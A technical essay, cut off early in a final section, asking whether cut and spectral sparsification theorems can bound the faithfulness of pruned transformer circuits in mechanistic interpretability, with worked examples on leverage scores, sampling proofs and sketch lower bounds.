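# What graph sparsification theory can guarantee about pruned neural circuits

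## Pruning a network's computational graph, and what a guarantee would have to say

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in steps a person could follow. Much of this work on language models studies *circuits*. A researcher picks one behaviour, draws the model as a graph of components and connections, and deletes connections until what remains, the circuit, is small but still produces the behaviour. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model often used in this research, has about 32,000 connections when drawn in the usual way, and published circuits for it keep from under a hundred to several thousand of them.

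Graph sparsification, a branch of theoretical computer science, seems to have the same aim. It studies how to replace a dense weighted graph, such as an electrical network with many wires, with a sparse graph that is nearly equivalent in some exactly defined respect. A *cut sparsifier*, for example, preserves the total weight of the edges between any set of nodes and the rest to within a chosen percentage. A *spectral sparsifier* satisfies a stronger condition of the same kind. The approximation is proven to hold for every division of the nodes, including those nobody has checked. Circuit researchers rarely have a comparable guarantee. They delete edges, run the remaining circuit on some test prompts, and report how well it did. This raises the question of whether sparsifier theory can define what it means for a circuit to be faithful to its model, or at least bound how unfaithful it can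 be.

### The transformer as a graph

A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, turns each input token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector (a list of numbers). A stack of layers updates these vectors, and the model uses the last vector to compute a score, or *logit*, for every token that might come next. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and *MLP blocks* (multilayer perceptrons, a small conventional type of neural network), which transform the vector at each position separately.

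The components exchange information through a running total, the *residual stream*. Every head and MLP block takes the current total as input and adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream is therefore the sum of the original input vector and all the outputs so far. They also showed that the heads within a layer act independently. The textbook formula stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, which is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own block of that matrix and summing the products.

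So the input to any component is a sum with one term for each earlier component. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, unroll the model this way, and the output of component $i$ becomes

$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j \text{ upstream of } i} y_j\Big),$$

where $y_0$ is the vector for the input text and $f_i$ is whatever the component computes. Each term in the sum becomes a directed edge from $j$ to $i$. The *computational graph* is the directed graph with the components as nodes and these terms as edges.

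A toy model with one layer, two heads and one MLP block has nine edges. The input feeds both heads, the MLP block and the final output (four edges), each head feeds the MLP block and the output (four more), and the MLP block feeds the output (one). The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Bhaskar and colleagues report 3.88 million edges for CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code. Most of these edges correspond to nothing in the program that runs the model. For example, no line of code links a head in layer 2 to an MLP block in layer 11. That edge exists because the components' outputs are added together, which lets a researcher follow the head's term through all the layers in between.

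Researchers choose how finely to draw the graph. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) lists the options for nodes: whole heads and MLP blocks, separate inputs for a head's queries, keys and values (the three vectors that determine where the head looks and what it copies), individual neurons, or a separate node for each position in the text. Saying that a circuit has 1% of the edges means little unless the reader knows which of these graphs the researcher started from.

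The resemblance to sparsification theory also weakens here. An edge in a computational graph carries a vector that changes with every prompt, rather than the single positive number attached to an edge in a weighted graph. The node that receives the vector then applies a nonlinear function to the sum of its inputs.

### Removing an edge

A circuit is a subgraph of the computational graph proposed as the part responsible for a behaviour. Testing the proposal means running the model with the other edges removed, but it isn't obvious how to remove an edge. The most literal way is to drop the term $y_j$ from the sum, which is the same as setting it to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, since nothing in training made it a baseline. Suppose a head outputs nearly the same vector on every prompt, and later components have come to depend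 on that constant offset. Zeroing the head could wreck the output even though the head carries no information about the prompt.

The general operation is therefore *ablation*, which means replacing the signal on a removed edge with another value. The replacement may be zero, the edge's average value over many prompts, or its value on a different prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds another option, the constant that reduces the model's performance the least. Choosing a replacement is unavoidable because the downstream component will compute something from whatever it receives.

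A standard test case shows how replacement from another prompt works. In *indirect object identification* (IOI), the model sees an unfinished sentence such as "Anna and Tom sat down to eat, and Tom passed the salt to" and should continue with "Anna". The researcher pairs each sentence with a corrupted version, for instance one with three different names, so that no name repeats and the cue disappears. Bhaskar and colleagues run both versions, record every component's output $\tilde{y}_j$ on the corrupted one, and compute

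$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j} \big[z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j\big]\Big),$$

where the sum now includes the input term and $z_{ji}$ is 1 for a kept edge and 0 for a removed one.

The sum in this formula always has its full number of terms, so the "pruned" model is the whole model with most of its connections taking their input from the wrong sentence. The kept edges enter the sum at their original strength, whereas a sparsifier usually strengthens the edges it keeps to make up for the ones it drops.

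*Faithfulness* is then how closely the circuit, with everything else ablated, reproduces the full model on a stated measure and set of inputs.

### How researchers find circuits

A network with 32,000 edges has $2^{32{,}000}$ possible subgraphs, too many to search. A shortcut is to test edges one at a time, which Conmy and colleagues automated in an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, ablating each node's incoming edges one by one and rerunning the model each time. It measures how far the output distribution is from the original using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. If ablating an edge increases the divergence by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC permanently removes that edge. On a task where GPT-2 Small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year,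 ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The algorithm is greedy, and in one experiment the order in which it visited the edges changed the result.

ACDC needs a fresh run of the model for every edge, which is slow for GPT-2 and hopeless for large models. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the reruns with calculus. If $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ are the signals on an edge for the original and corrupted prompts, and $L$ is the measure of performance, then the effect of swapping one for the other is approximately

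$$(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this score for every edge at once, and the circuit is the top $k$ edges by absolute value. The approximation is poor. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues compared the scores with the true effects of ablating each edge and found $R^2 = 0.27$. The method still recovered circuits found by hand better than ACDC overall, which they called surprising.

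Scoring edges separately has a deeper problem than a poor linear fit, because extracting a circuit removes thousands of edges together, and their separate effects may not add up to the joint effect. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the case of two edges that enter the same component. If ablating them changes the component's input by $\Delta m_1$ and $\Delta m_2$, the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects by about $\Delta m_1^{\top} Q\, \Delta m_2$ for small changes, where $Q$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the performance measure. Unless that term vanishes, a researcher cannot predict the effect of removing both edges from their individual scores alone.

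Learning a mask avoids this problem, at least in principle. Bhaskar and colleagues let each $z_{ji}$ take any value between 0 and 1, adjusted all of them together by gradient descent to keep the KL divergence low while pushing most of them towards zero, and rounded them at the end. On GPT-2 Small, they matched the faithfulness of earlier circuits with fewer than half the edges. In CodeLlama-13B, they removed more than 99.96% of the edges, and the remaining circuits still matched the model's performance on the task.

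Each of these methods gives a researcher a subgraph and a score on some prompts, but none finds a unique answer. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models and found that repeated runs gave different subgraphs that worked about equally well. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer.

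### Why a score on some prompts is not enough

A good score may be enough for a researcher who is curious about how GPT-2 handles names. An auditor who uses a circuit to check a model for dangerous or faulty behaviour needs more, because they will trust the circuit on inputs that nobody tested and will care most about the rare inputs where the model does something wrong.

On current evidence, that trust would be misplaced. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested four IOI circuits for GPT-2 Small, one built by hand and three found automatically, and scored the prompts where the model picks the right name separately from those where it picks the wrong one. When the removed signals were replaced with averages, the circuits agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of its correct answers but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The test has two candidate names,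 so whenever a circuit failed to reproduce an error, it gave the right answer. An auditor who studied the circuit would therefore miss most of the model's errors.

The usual averages barely reflect whether a circuit reproduces the model's errors. One of the test sets that Zhang and colleagues used has 225 model errors among 26,000 prompts. A circuit that reproduced every correct answer but none of the errors would still agree with the model on more than 99% of the prompts.

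Small changes to the input can do similar damage. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, extracted circuits from image classifiers in the usual way, by checking sampled inputs, then used verification software to check a continuous neighbourhood of slightly altered images. The circuits stayed within tolerance over the entire neighbourhood in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. These are small vision networks, and the result may not carry over directly to language models, but there seems little reason to expect circuits in language models to be more robust.

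### Four questions to put to any guarantee

"This circuit is guaranteed faithful" is not yet a statement anyone could prove or refute. It becomes one when its author answers four questions:

1. What quantity does the circuit preserve?
2. Over which inputs, and which interventions on the removed parts?
3. With what kind of error: relative or absolute, average or worst case?
4. At what size?

The preserved quantity could be the full output distribution, the difference between two logits, or only which of two answers scores higher. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) proves exact agreement for a three-edge circuit that closes quotation marks, but only on the choice between a single and a double quote. The circuit could be badly wrong about every other token without contradicting the proof. A spectral sparsifier preserves a certain quadratic form of the graph, and the central difficulty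 in applying the theory to circuits is determining whether that form has anything to do with a model's output.

A guarantee must also specify which inputs it covers. Somani's proof covers 1,280 listed prompts, on a model that Somani modified to make the proof possible, and the solver found a counterexample outside the list. The guarantee must specify the ablation rule too, because a circuit that works when the removed edges carry averages may fail when they carry signals from another prompt. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a version of faithfulness that must hold for every value the removed parts could take as the input varies over a region.

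Whether a guarantee bounds relative or absolute error affects which prompts it covers. Suppose the preserved quantity is the logit gap between the right name and the wrong one, which is positive when the model is right. If the circuit keeps that gap within a relative error of 20%, the gap's sign cannot change, so the circuit gives the model's answer on every prompt, including those the model gets wrong. An absolute error bound of 0.5 guarantees the same answer only on prompts where the gap's magnitude exceeds 0.5. Zhang and colleagues point out that models' errors may cluster where the gap is small, which is where an absolute bound is weakest, although comparing prompts with equal gaps did not remove the discrepancy on IOI.

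Sparsifiers bound relative error in the worst case, whereas circuit discovery mostly measures absolute error on average, and converting one into the other is not straightforward. ACDC does imply a bound. Each deletion raises the average divergence by less than $\tau$, so the total on the prompts it used is below $\tau$ times the number of deletions. With $\tau = 0.003$, a setting that Zhang and colleagues used, and some 32,000 edges, this comes to about 95. That bound is too loose to be informative, because even replacing the model with a uniform guess over GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a divergence of at most 11.

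A guarantee must also limit the circuit's size, because the full graph is a perfectly faithful circuit of itself. Sparsification theorems cap the number of edges before anyone looks at the particular graph, but circuit methods have no such cap. Requiring exactness can leave the circuit large. When Somani required a circuit for matching brackets to agree exactly with the model, the extraction kept all 144 attention heads.

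### Has anyone connected the two fields?

Searches of arXiv and the web in early December 2026 found no faithfulness bound for a transformer circuit derived from a cut or spectral sparsifier. One could exist under different vocabulary, but the nearest results all sparsify something other than a circuit. Krishnagopal (2026), in *Spectral Graph Sparsification Preserves Representation Geometry in Graph Neural Networks*, proves that spectrally sparsifying a graph neural network's input graph nearly preserves the network's hidden representations. Laenen (2023), in *One-Shot Neural Network Pruning via Spectral Graph Sparsification*, applies the theory to a network's own weights to reduce the computation needed to run it. *SALMAN* (2025) uses sparsification as a step in measuring how robust language models are. Judging whether a bound for circuits is possible therefore requires combining the theorems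 about graphs with the experiments on models.

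## What cut and spectral sparsifiers preserve

Sparsifier theorems apply to undirected graphs in which each edge has a single nonnegative weight. Directed graphs, such as a transformer's computational graph, need separate theorems.

### Cuts

A *cut* divides the nodes of a graph into two sets, and its value is the total weight of the edges between them. Cut values determine quantities such as the maximum flow from $s$ to $t$, which equals the smallest value of any cut separating those two nodes. If two graphs have nearly the same cut values, an algorithm that computes such a quantity can run on whichever has fewer edges.

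Write $w_G(S)$ for the total weight of the edges of $G$ that leave a set of nodes $S$. A graph $H$ on the same nodes is a *cut sparsifier* of $G$ with error $\varepsilon$ if it has few edges and

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,w_G(S) \le w_H(S) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,w_G(S) \quad \text{for every } S.$$

Benczúr and Karger proved in *Randomized Approximation Schemes for Cuts and Flows in Capacitated Graphs* that every graph with $n$ nodes has a cut sparsifier with at most a constant times $n \log n/\varepsilon^2$ edges. A dense graph has about $n^2/2$ edges, so the fraction of edges the sparsifier needs shrinks as $n$ grows.

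The simplest way to sparsify a graph is to keep each edge with the same probability $p$ and multiply the surviving weights by $1/p$. This preserves the value of every cut on average, but a cut with few edges can easily lose all of them. Benczúr and Karger therefore vary the probability according to each edge's *strength*, the largest $k$ for which the edge lies inside a group of nodes that no cut of value less than $k$ can split. They keep stronger edges with lower probability and multiply the weights of those that survive by a larger factor. An edge deep inside a dense cluster crosses only cuts that many other edges also cross, so removing it has little effect on any cut's value.

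The proof must cover all $2^{n-1}-1$ cuts, and a small chance of failure on each could add up to near-certain failure on at least one. It works because most cuts are so large that a big relative error is exponentially unlikely.

### From cuts to a quadratic form

The *Laplacian* of a weighted graph is the matrix $L$ whose diagonal entry for node $u$ is the total weight of the edges at $u$, and whose entry for two different nodes $u$ and $v$ is $-w_{uv}$. Its use comes from the following identity. If a vector $x$ assigns a number $x_u$ to each node, then

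$$x^{\top} L x = \sum_{uv} w_{uv}(x_u - x_v)^2,$$

where the sum runs over the edges. For an electrical network in which $w_{uv}$ is the conductance of a wire and $x_u$ the voltage at a node, this is the power that the network gives off as heat.

Let $x_u$ be 1 for the nodes in $S$ and 0 for the others. Each edge contributes its weight to $x^{\top}Lx$ if it crosses the cut and nothing otherwise, so $x^{\top}Lx$ is the value of the cut. Cuts are the special case in which $x$ contains only zeros and ones.

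Spielman and Teng (2008), in *Spectral Sparsification of Graphs*, extended the requirement to all real vectors. In the usual notation, a reweighted subgraph $H$ with few edges is a *spectral sparsifier* of $G$ if

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,x^{\top}L_G x \le x^{\top}L_H x \le (1+\varepsilon)\,x^{\top}L_G x \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathbb{R}^n.$$

Since this covers every vector of zeros and ones, a spectral sparsifier is also a cut sparsifier with the same $\varepsilon$.

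The converse fails, because a graph can preserve every cut without preserving the quadratic form. In an example from Spielman and Teng, $H$ consists of $n$ groups of $k$ nodes arranged in a ring, with every node joined to every node in the two neighbouring groups. The graph $G$ is $H$ plus one edge between nodes on opposite sides of the ring. Every cut of $H$ has a value of at least $2k$, so the extra edge increases any cut by at most a fraction $1/(2k)$. Now let $x$ assign each node its group's distance around the ring from the group where the extra edge starts. Neighbouring groups differ by 1, so each of the $nk^2$ ordinary edges contributes 1 to the quadratic form, while the extra edge contributes $(n/2)^2$. With 4,000 groups of 10 nodes, $H$ preserves every cut to within 5%, but $x^{\top}Lx$ is 400,000 in $H$ and 4,400,000 in $G$.

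This happens because the differences are squared. A cut sparsifier preserves $\sum w_{uv}|x_u - x_v|$ for every real $x$, because that sum is the integral, over all thresholds $t$, of the value of the cut between the nodes with $x_u > t$ and the rest. No such formula exists for the squared differences, which give far more weight to one large difference than to many small ones with the same total.

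The spectral condition preserves more than cuts. Spielman and Srivastava (2008) point out in *Graph Sparsification by Effective Resistances* that every eigenvalue of the Laplacian stays within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$. Similar bounds hold for the eigenvalues that describe random walks on the graph. *Partially-Dynamic All-Pairs Maxflow and Effective Resistance via Stable Sparsifiers* (2026) uses the cut condition to show that maximum flows between pairs of nodes also stay within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$. Spielman and Teng wanted sparsifiers for solving linear systems $Lx = b$, because a sparse $L_H$ is a good substitute for $L_G$ in an iterative solver.

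Cut and spectral sparsifiers do not preserve path lengths. In a complete graph every two nodes are one step apart, but in any sparse replacement most pairs are at least two steps apart. This is a problem for reading a circuit off a sparsifier, since circuit researchers usually want to know which route the information takes.

### Which edges are hard to replace

Spectral sparsification needs a measure of how much each edge matters, and the electrical picture supplies one. Treat each edge as a wire whose conductance is its weight. Send one unit of current into node $u$ and take it out at node $v$. The resulting voltage between them is their *effective resistance*, $R_{uv}$. To compute it, let $b$ be the vector with $+1$ at $u$, $-1$ at $v$ and zeros elsewhere. The laws of Kirchhoff and Ohm together say that the voltages $y$ satisfy $Ly = b$, which gives

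$$R_{uv} = b^{\top}L^{+}b.$$

Here $L^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $L$, which replaces the ordinary inverse because $L$ sends every constant vector to zero.

The *leverage score* of an edge is its weight times the effective resistance between its ends, $\ell_e = w_e R_e$. If the edge is the only connection between its ends, the effective resistance is $1/w_e$ and the score is 1. Every alternative route lowers the resistance, and with it the score. An equivalent definition is

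$$\ell_e = \max_x \frac{w_e (x_u - x_v)^2}{x^{\top}Lx},$$

the largest share of the quadratic form that the edge can account for on any vector. A score of 0.04 means that deleting the edge can never change $x^{\top}Lx$ by more than 4%.

In a connected graph, the scores sum to $n-1$. When all weights are 1, an edge's score is the probability that it appears in a random spanning tree (a minimal set of edges that connects all the nodes), and every spanning tree has $n-1$ edges. So in a graph with many edges per node, most scores are low.

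Suppose two complete graphs of 50 nodes each, with every edge of weight 1, are joined by a single bridge edge of weight 0.5, giving 2,451 edges in total. The bridge is the only connection between the two complete graphs, so its effective resistance is $1/0.5 = 2$ and its leverage score is 1.

For an edge inside a cluster, current can take the direct wire, with conductance 1, or go through any of the 48 other nodes, with conductance 1/2 for each two-step path. By symmetry, those 48 nodes all have the same voltage, so no current flows between them. The total conductance is $1 + 48/2 = 25$, so the effective resistance is $1/25 = 0.04$, and the score is the same. The scores of the 2,450 inner edges sum to 98 and the bridge's score is 1, so the total is 99, or $n-1$.

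Pruning by weight removes the bridge first, because it is the lightest edge in the graph. The cut between the two clusters then falls from 0.5 to 0, a relative error of 100%, even though the total weight falls by only 0.02% and neither end of the bridge loses more than about 1% of the weight attached to it. Strengthening other edges cannot repair this error, because none of them crosses the cut. So for any $\varepsilon$ below 1, every sparsifier that is a subgraph of this graph keeps the bridge. Spielman and Teng discuss nearly the same graph and add that no other edge in it is particularly important.

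Uniform random sampling does little better than pruning by weight. Oveis Gharan (2023), in *Lecture 14*, uses a graph whose clusters are joined by a single edge to show that uniform sampling down to about $n \log n$ edges will most likely disconnect the clusters. Even when sampling keeps 10% of the edges, it removes the connecting edge 90% of the time.

### Sampling by leverage

Spielman and Srivastava's algorithm keeps edges at random, with probabilities proportional to their leverage scores. They drew a fixed number of edges with replacement. Baumann and Zöcklein (2026), in *Parallel Spectral Graph Sparsification via Low Diameter Decompositions*, state a version with one independent coin flip per edge, which is easier to follow:

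1. Compute the leverage score $\ell_e$ of every edge.
2. Set $p_e = \min(1, \rho\,\ell_e)$, where $\rho$ is a constant times $\log n/\varepsilon^2$.
3. Keep each edge independently with probability $p_e$, and give each kept edge the new weight $w_e/p_e$.

The expected number of kept edges is at most $\rho \sum_e \ell_e = \rho\,(n-1)$, which is where the size $O(n\log n/\varepsilon^2)$ comes from.

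Setting $\rho = 5$ (too small for the theorem, but convenient) in the two-cluster graph shows the effect of the last step. The bridge has $p_e = 1$ and keeps its weight of 0.5. Each inner edge survives with probability 0.2, and survivors get weight 5. About 490 inner edges remain, and the total weight at a typical node is still close to 49. Without the reweighting it would be about 10, an error of 80% on the cut that separates that node from the rest. Multiplying all the surviving weights by 5 would fix this but make the bridge five times too strong, so the edges need different factors. Batson, Spielman and Srivastava (2008), in *Twice-Ramanujan Sparsifiers*, note that for some unweighted graphs, every good spectral sparsifier must have widely varying weights.

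Exact scores are slow to compute for a large graph, but rough scores are good enough. Spielman and Srivastava show that if the scores are off by a factor of at most $\alpha$, the error grows from $\varepsilon$ to at most about $\alpha\varepsilon$ for the same number of samples. They estimate all the effective resistances by solving about $\log n$ linear systems. Baumann and Zöcklein avoid linear systems. Their algorithm repeatedly deletes edges at random, splits the remaining graph into clusters of small diameter, and checks whether the two ends of an edge usually land in the same cluster. If they do, the edge has many substitutes and a low score.

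### Why the sampling works

The sampling theorem covers infinitely many vectors, which can't be checked one by one, so the proof reduces the claim to one about the eigenvalues of a single random matrix. Harvey (2015), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof with explicit constants for a variant that samples each edge in several rounds. The same argument works with one round.

Let $b_e$ be the vector with $+1$ and $-1$ at the two ends of edge $e$, so that $L = \sum_e w_e b_e b_e^{\top}$. Rescale each of these vectors to $v_e = \sqrt{w_e}\,L^{-1/2} b_e$, with the inverse taken through the pseudoinverse as before. Apart from the constant direction, on which both quadratic forms are zero anyway,

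$$\sum_e v_e v_e^{\top} = I \quad\text{and}\quad \|v_e\|^2 = w_e\, b_e^{\top}L^{+}b_e = \ell_e.$$

After this change of coordinates, $H$ is a spectral sparsifier exactly when every eigenvalue of

$$M = \sum_{e \text{ kept}} \frac{1}{p_e}\, v_e v_e^{\top}$$

lies between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. The average of $M$ over the coin flips is the identity, because each edge appears with probability $p_e$ and with a factor of $1/p_e$.

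What remains is to show that $M$ is usually close to its average. The ordinary Chernoff bound does this for sums of independent random numbers between 0 and some maximum, and Tropp (2010), in *User-friendly tail bounds for sums of random matrices*, proves a matrix version. Suppose that independent random symmetric $n \times n$ matrices have eigenvalues between 0 and $R$ and that their sum averages to the identity. In Harvey's simplified form, the probability that some eigenvalue of the sum falls outside $[1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon]$ is then at most

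$$n\,e^{-\varepsilon^2/3R} + n\,e^{-\varepsilon^2/2R}.$$

The matrix of a kept edge has one nonzero eigenvalue, $\ell_e/p_e$, which equals $1/\rho$ whenever $p_e < 1$. So sampling by leverage gives every randomly kept edge the same maximum influence on the result, and the bound applies with $R = 1/\rho$. Edges with $p_e = 1$ involve no randomness, and the proof can split them into pieces small enough to satisfy the bound. With $\rho = 6\ln n/\varepsilon^2$, the bound's two terms are $1/n$ and $1/n^2$, so the sampling fails with probability at most $2/n$.

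These constants matter for small graphs. In the two-cluster graph with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\rho$ is about 110, so $\rho\,\ell_e$ is above 4 for every inner edge, and the algorithm keeps all 2,451 edges. At the sampling rate the proof requires, the algorithm could drop edges only if each cluster had over 300 nodes. A lower rate may well work in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Pruning a circuit usually violates several of the conditions in this proof. One condition is reweighting, which makes the average of $M$ the identity. Without it, the average is $\sum_e p_e v_e v_e^{\top}$, which shrinks the dense parts of the graph but not the bridges. A sample that stays close to its average then approximates this matrix instead of the identity.

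The square root $\sqrt{w_e}$ requires nonnegative weights, and so does the condition that no matrix in the sum has a negative eigenvalue. Nonnegative weights also prevent the terms of $x^{\top}Lx$ from cancelling. If some weights were negative, large terms could sum to nearly zero, and a small relative error on that sum would require almost perfect accuracy on each term. Tropp's matrix Bernstein inequality drops the sign condition, but it bounds the absolute deviation instead of the relative one. Spielman and Srivastava remark that sparsification methods with this kind of absolute guarantee would preserve only the large cuts in a graph. Such a method could remove the bridge in the two-cluster graph.

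The Chernoff bound applies because edges are sampled independently. Many circuit methods instead keep the top $k$ edges by score, which involves no randomness, so this argument doesn't apply to them. But sparsifiers can also be constructed by dependent sampling or deterministically.

### How few edges are enough

Spielman and Teng's first bound on the size of a spectral sparsifier was $O(n(\log n)^7/\varepsilon^2)$ edges, according to *Sparse quadratic forms and their geometric applications (after Batson, Spielman and Srivastava)* (2011). Leverage sampling reduced the $(\log n)^7$ factor to $\log n$, but independent sampling cannot remove the remaining $\log n$. Harvey's example is the complete graph, where independently sampling fewer than about $\log n$ edges per node will probably leave some node with no edges.

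Batson and colleagues removed it by choosing the edges deterministically. For any $d > 1$, they proved that every graph $G$ has a reweighted subgraph $H$ with at most $\lceil d(n-1) \rceil$ edges such that

$$x^{\top}L_G x \le x^{\top}L_H x \le \frac{d+1+2\sqrt{d}}{d+1-2\sqrt{d}}\; x^{\top}L_G x \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Their algorithm starts from the zero matrix and adds one reweighted edge at a time, in the same rescaled coordinates as before. It keeps all the matrix's eigenvalues between a lower and an upper barrier, and raises each barrier by a fixed amount at each step. Each barrier has a potential function that grows without limit as any eigenvalue approaches that barrier. The main step of the proof is showing that the algorithm can always add some edge, with some weight, without increasing either potential. When the algorithm stops, the ratio between the barriers is the fraction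 in the theorem.

That fraction is 9 for $d = 4$ and about 1.5 for $d = 100$. Scaling all the weights of $H$ by a suitable constant puts the bound in the usual form with $\varepsilon = 2\sqrt{d}/(d+1)$, which is 0.8 for $d = 4$ and about 0.2 for $d = 100$. For large $d$ the error is roughly $2/\sqrt{d}$, so halving it takes four times as many edges.

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. A coarse computational graph with one node for each of these, plus an input node and an output node, has 158 nodes and at most 12,403 edges. If these edges were undirected and had positive weights, setting $d = 4$ would guarantee a sparsifier with 628 edges, but only up to a factor of 9. At $d = 100$ the theorem allows 15,700 edges, more than the graph has. Circuits are meant to leave out most of the network, but a sparsifier of a connected graph must keep every node connected, which takes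 at least 157 edges here. The 68-edge circuit that ACDC found for completing years therefore could not qualify at any $\varepsilon$ below 1.

No algorithm can improve the general bound by more than a constant factor. *On Sketching Quadratic Forms* (Andoni et al., 2015) proves that for any $\varepsilon$ between $1/\sqrt{n}$ and 1, there is a graph for which every cut sparsifier has at least a constant times $n/\varepsilon^2$ edges, even if the sparsifier can use edges that aren't in the graph. Particular graphs can still need fewer edges. *Cut Sparsification of the Clique Beyond the Ramanujan Bound* (2020) gives evidence, conditional on a conjecture, that preserving only the cuts of a complete graph needs fewer edges than preserving its whole quadratic form to the same accuracy.

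A graph usually has many different sparsifiers. Two independent samples of a large complete graph share few edges, but both can satisfy the spectral condition. Similarly, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues found that repeated circuit searches give different subgraphs that work about equally well. However, *Optimal Lower Bounds for Sketching Graph Cuts* (Carlson, Kolla and colleagues, 2017) shows that two graphs in which every node has $d$ edges must share a constant fraction of their edges if they approximate each other's cuts significantly better than a random graph approximates the complete graph. No comparable theorem seems to exist for circuits.

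The theory also extends beyond graphs, to sums of positive semidefinite matrices. A matrix $A$ is *positive semidefinite* if it is symmetric and $x^{\top}Ax$ is never negative. Each edge contributes one such matrix, $w_e b_e b_e^{\top}$, to the Laplacian. *Sparsifying Sums of Positive Semidefinite Matrices* (Basu, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) reviews the general result that any sum of $n \times n$ positive semidefinite matrices has a reweighted version with $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$ terms and relative error $\varepsilon$. Such a sum could suit a network better than a graph does, because a term can be the squared length of a vector that a connection carries, provided the vector depends linearly on $x$. But the bound does not guarantee that any term can be dropped. Basu and colleagues construct sums in which, whichever term is dropped, there is a vector $x$ on which the remaining terms are all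 zero and the full sum is not, so reweighting them cannot help.

### All vectors at once, or each vector separately

The guarantees so far hold for all vectors simultaneously. The sampling fails with probability at most $2/n$, and if it succeeds, every vector satisfies the bound. Andoni and colleagues call this the "for all" guarantee. They contrast it with the weaker "for each" guarantee, under which any single vector fixed in advance gets an accurate answer with high probability.

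A graph with 100 nodes has about $6 \times 10^{29}$ cuts. If a random summary of the graph has a 1% chance of giving a wrong answer for any given cut, it will give about $6 \times 10^{27}$ wrong answers on average, and someone who can inspect the summary may be able to find them.

Andoni and colleagues study *sketches*, which are summaries of a matrix in any format, such as a sparse graph. The table gives the number of bits a sketch needs for relative error $\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

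| Matrix and vectors | For all $x$ at once | For each fixed $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any matrix | $n^2$ | $n^2$ |
| Any positive semidefinite matrix | $n^2$ | $n/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Graph Laplacian | $n/\varepsilon^2$ | $n/\varepsilon$ |
| Graph Laplacian, cuts only | $n/\varepsilon^2$ | $n/\varepsilon$ |

Most of these figures come from Andoni and colleagues or from earlier work they collect. For a Laplacian with arbitrary fixed vectors, they reached $n/\varepsilon^{1.6}$, and *Efficient Õ(n/ε) Spectral Sketches for the Laplacian and its Pseudoinverse* (2017) reduced this to $n/\varepsilon$. The $n^2$ entry for positive semidefinite matrices is consistent with the result on sums of such matrices, since each of the $n/\varepsilon^2$ surviving terms may take many numbers to write down.

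The first row is discouraging for neural networks. For an arbitrary matrix, whose quadratic form can be positive or negative, no sketch takes much less space than storing the whole matrix, even under the weaker guarantee. A "for all" guarantee with substantial compression appears only when the matrix is a Laplacian or close to one.

The smaller "for each" sketches for cuts rely on a method that a sparse subgraph cannot use. They store the exact total edge weight at every node. To estimate a cut around $S$, the sketch adds these totals over the nodes in $S$ and subtracts twice the weight of the edges inside $S$, which it estimates from a small sample. Once the sketch has separated out the edges between loosely connected parts of the graph, this difference has a smaller random error than a direct estimate of the crossing edges' weight.

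Andoni and colleagues' lower bound shows why the stronger guarantee, accuracy on all cuts at once, requires a larger sketch. They build a graph in which some nodes have slightly more neighbours than usual in a chosen set, but each excess is too small to detect from the approximate value of any single cut. If a sketch is accurate on all cuts, someone can query every cut of a certain kind and pick the one with the largest value. The small excesses add up in that cut, so it identifies most of those nodes. The sketch must therefore store enough information to recover most of them.

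Neither a circuit's average score on test prompts nor a "for each" guarantee protects against an input picked after seeing the circuit or sketch, which is how an auditor looks for failures. A "for each" guarantee can still be enough if the list of questions is short and does not depend on the sketch. Andoni and colleagues use this to find the smallest cut of a graph whose edges are spread over several servers. They first use an ordinary cut sparsifier with an error of 0.2 to narrow the search to about $n^2$ candidate cuts. They then measure these candidates precisely with separate "for each" sketches, repeated until each candidate fails with probability at most $1/n^4$, so with high probability all the answers are accurate.

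## How circuit discovery measures faithfulness

Unlike a sparsifier's error, a circuit's error has no standard definition. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), who introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), point out that researchers often define faithfulness ad hoc and with different aims. Some want to find the components that help the model do a task, while others want every component that affects its performance, including those that make it worse.

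### Three ways to compare a circuit with its model

A common measure uses the gap between two logits. Let $m(C)$ be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer, averaged over the test prompts, when the model runs with everything outside the circuit $C$ ablated. Write $N$ for the full model and $\varnothing$ for the model with everything ablated. The *recovered logit difference* is then

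$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

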